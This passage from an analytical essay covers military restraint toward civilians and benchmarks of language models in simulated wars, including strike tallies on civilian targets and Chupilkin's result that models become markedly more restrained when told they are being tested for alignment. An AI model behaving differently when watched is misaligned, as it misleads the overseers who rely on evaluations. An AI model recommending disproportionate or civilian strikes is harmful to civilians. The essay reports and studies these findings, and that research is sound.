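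Critics complained that the restrictions put troops in danger. US deaths rose from about 155 in 2008 to about 500 in 2010, but the number of troops rose about as fast, and they were also moving into Taliban strongholds, so we can't tell from these totals whether restraint led to more soldiers' deaths. Felter and Shapiro consider it unclear how much risk to their own forces commanders must accept to protect civilians. Whoever writes the objective has to answer this question, because calling off an air strike may save a family but leave a patrol exposed. Critics quoted by War on the Rocks fear that habits of restraint from counterinsurgency would cause hesitation and more deaths in a large war.

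McChrystal's successors kept the directive but adjusted it. In the version published by U.S. Central Command, General David Petraeus stressed troops' right to defend themselves and wanted to give them the confidence to act "when it matters most". General John Allen's November 2011 revision still gave priority to preventing civilian casualties (ISAF, 2011).

In 2009, McChrystal's order had to reach the people who planned and called in strikes. A similar order today would also have to reach whoever maintains the ranking software. Otherwise officers would apply the new priorities to a list that the software had sorted by the old ones.

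### Testing language models' tolerance for civilian harm

A large language model has no penalty weight for civilian harm that an officer can look up. If it helps suggest or rank targets, as Claude reportedly did within Maven, people have to infer from its outputs how much weight it gives civilian harm.

The 2025 benchmark *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* does this with a simulated air war. The same model runs six fictional countries, each of which chooses up to three actions per turn for 14 turns. The 30 available actions include diplomacy and attacks on military, civilian and "dual-use" targets, such as power stations and ports that serve both civilians and armed forces. Each civilian or dual-use target has an assumed death toll, averaged from three real attacks. A strike on a bridge counts as 5 deaths and one on a hospital as 210. Three models were tested in 30 simulations each.

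| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The assumed toll per strike on these targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A model that seems restrained when answering a single question could therefore behave differently as a crisis develops.

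Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions (three per turn for each of six countries, over 14 turns), so GPT-4o's 1.5 strikes on civilian targets were about 0.6 per cent of that maximum. Half of the available actions were attacks, which may have encouraged aggression. There was no human comparison group, and all three models are now old.

Like a cap per strike, the benchmark's average toll per strike doesn't account for the number of strikes, so it understates the difference between models. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 28.4 deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target and Gemini-2.5 averaged 17.6, a ratio of 1.6. But LLaMA-3.1 also struck more of these targets. Multiplying the averages by the number of strikes gives about 590 deaths per simulation for LLaMA-3.1 and 280 for Gemini-2.5, a ratio of 2.1.

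Newer tests mostly measure whether models can answer questions about the law or follow it. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military rules, and average scores ranged from 81 to 95 per cent. GPT-4o was among the best, with 95 per cent, but the same model, or a version of it, chose at least one civilian target in about a third of the crisis simulations. Evidently, a model can answer questions about a rule correctly and still not apply it when nobody mentions it.

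*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real decisions by asking nine models what to do in 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945. The share of legally compliant recommendations ranged from 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, making up 38 per cent of the total. Models that failed to mention a legal constraint were more likely to break it, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to a failure to notice the rule. Three of the nine models also graded the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers, and this may have favoured those three.

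Compressing the small models to run on weaker hardware reduced their legal compliance more than their tactical quality. When Li and colleagues stored Llama-3.2-3B's numbers with 4 bits instead of 16, its tactical quality score fell by about 40 per cent and its legal compliance by about 75 per cent. If an army tests the full model but installs a compressed one in a vehicle, the installed model could lack much of the restraint measured in testing.

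A test from September 2026 comes closest to estimating a penalty weight. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied five features of the decision, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, each of which was either low or high. He tested every combination, so he could calculate how much each feature changed the answer. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models. On average, going from few to many civilian victims changed the answer about 70 per cent as much as going from a low to a high chance of success.

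Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one extra sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness to start the war fell from 21 to 7. Civilian victims became the most important factor for 12 models, and their average effect was now about 10 per cent larger than that of success. Most of this shift came from the models giving less weight to success, as the weight they gave to civilians hardly changed.

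The experiment concerned the decision to start a war, and "low" and "high" can't be converted into a number of deaths. But an army could use the same method for strikes. It could vary the expected civilian deaths from none to 20, along with the value of the target, and calculate how many deaths a model accepts for a given gain. Chupilkin's result suggests that the testers should not announce what they are measuring. Officers could answer the same questions to provide the missing human comparison, and their answers might show that two commanders in the same headquarters weigh civilian deaths very differently.
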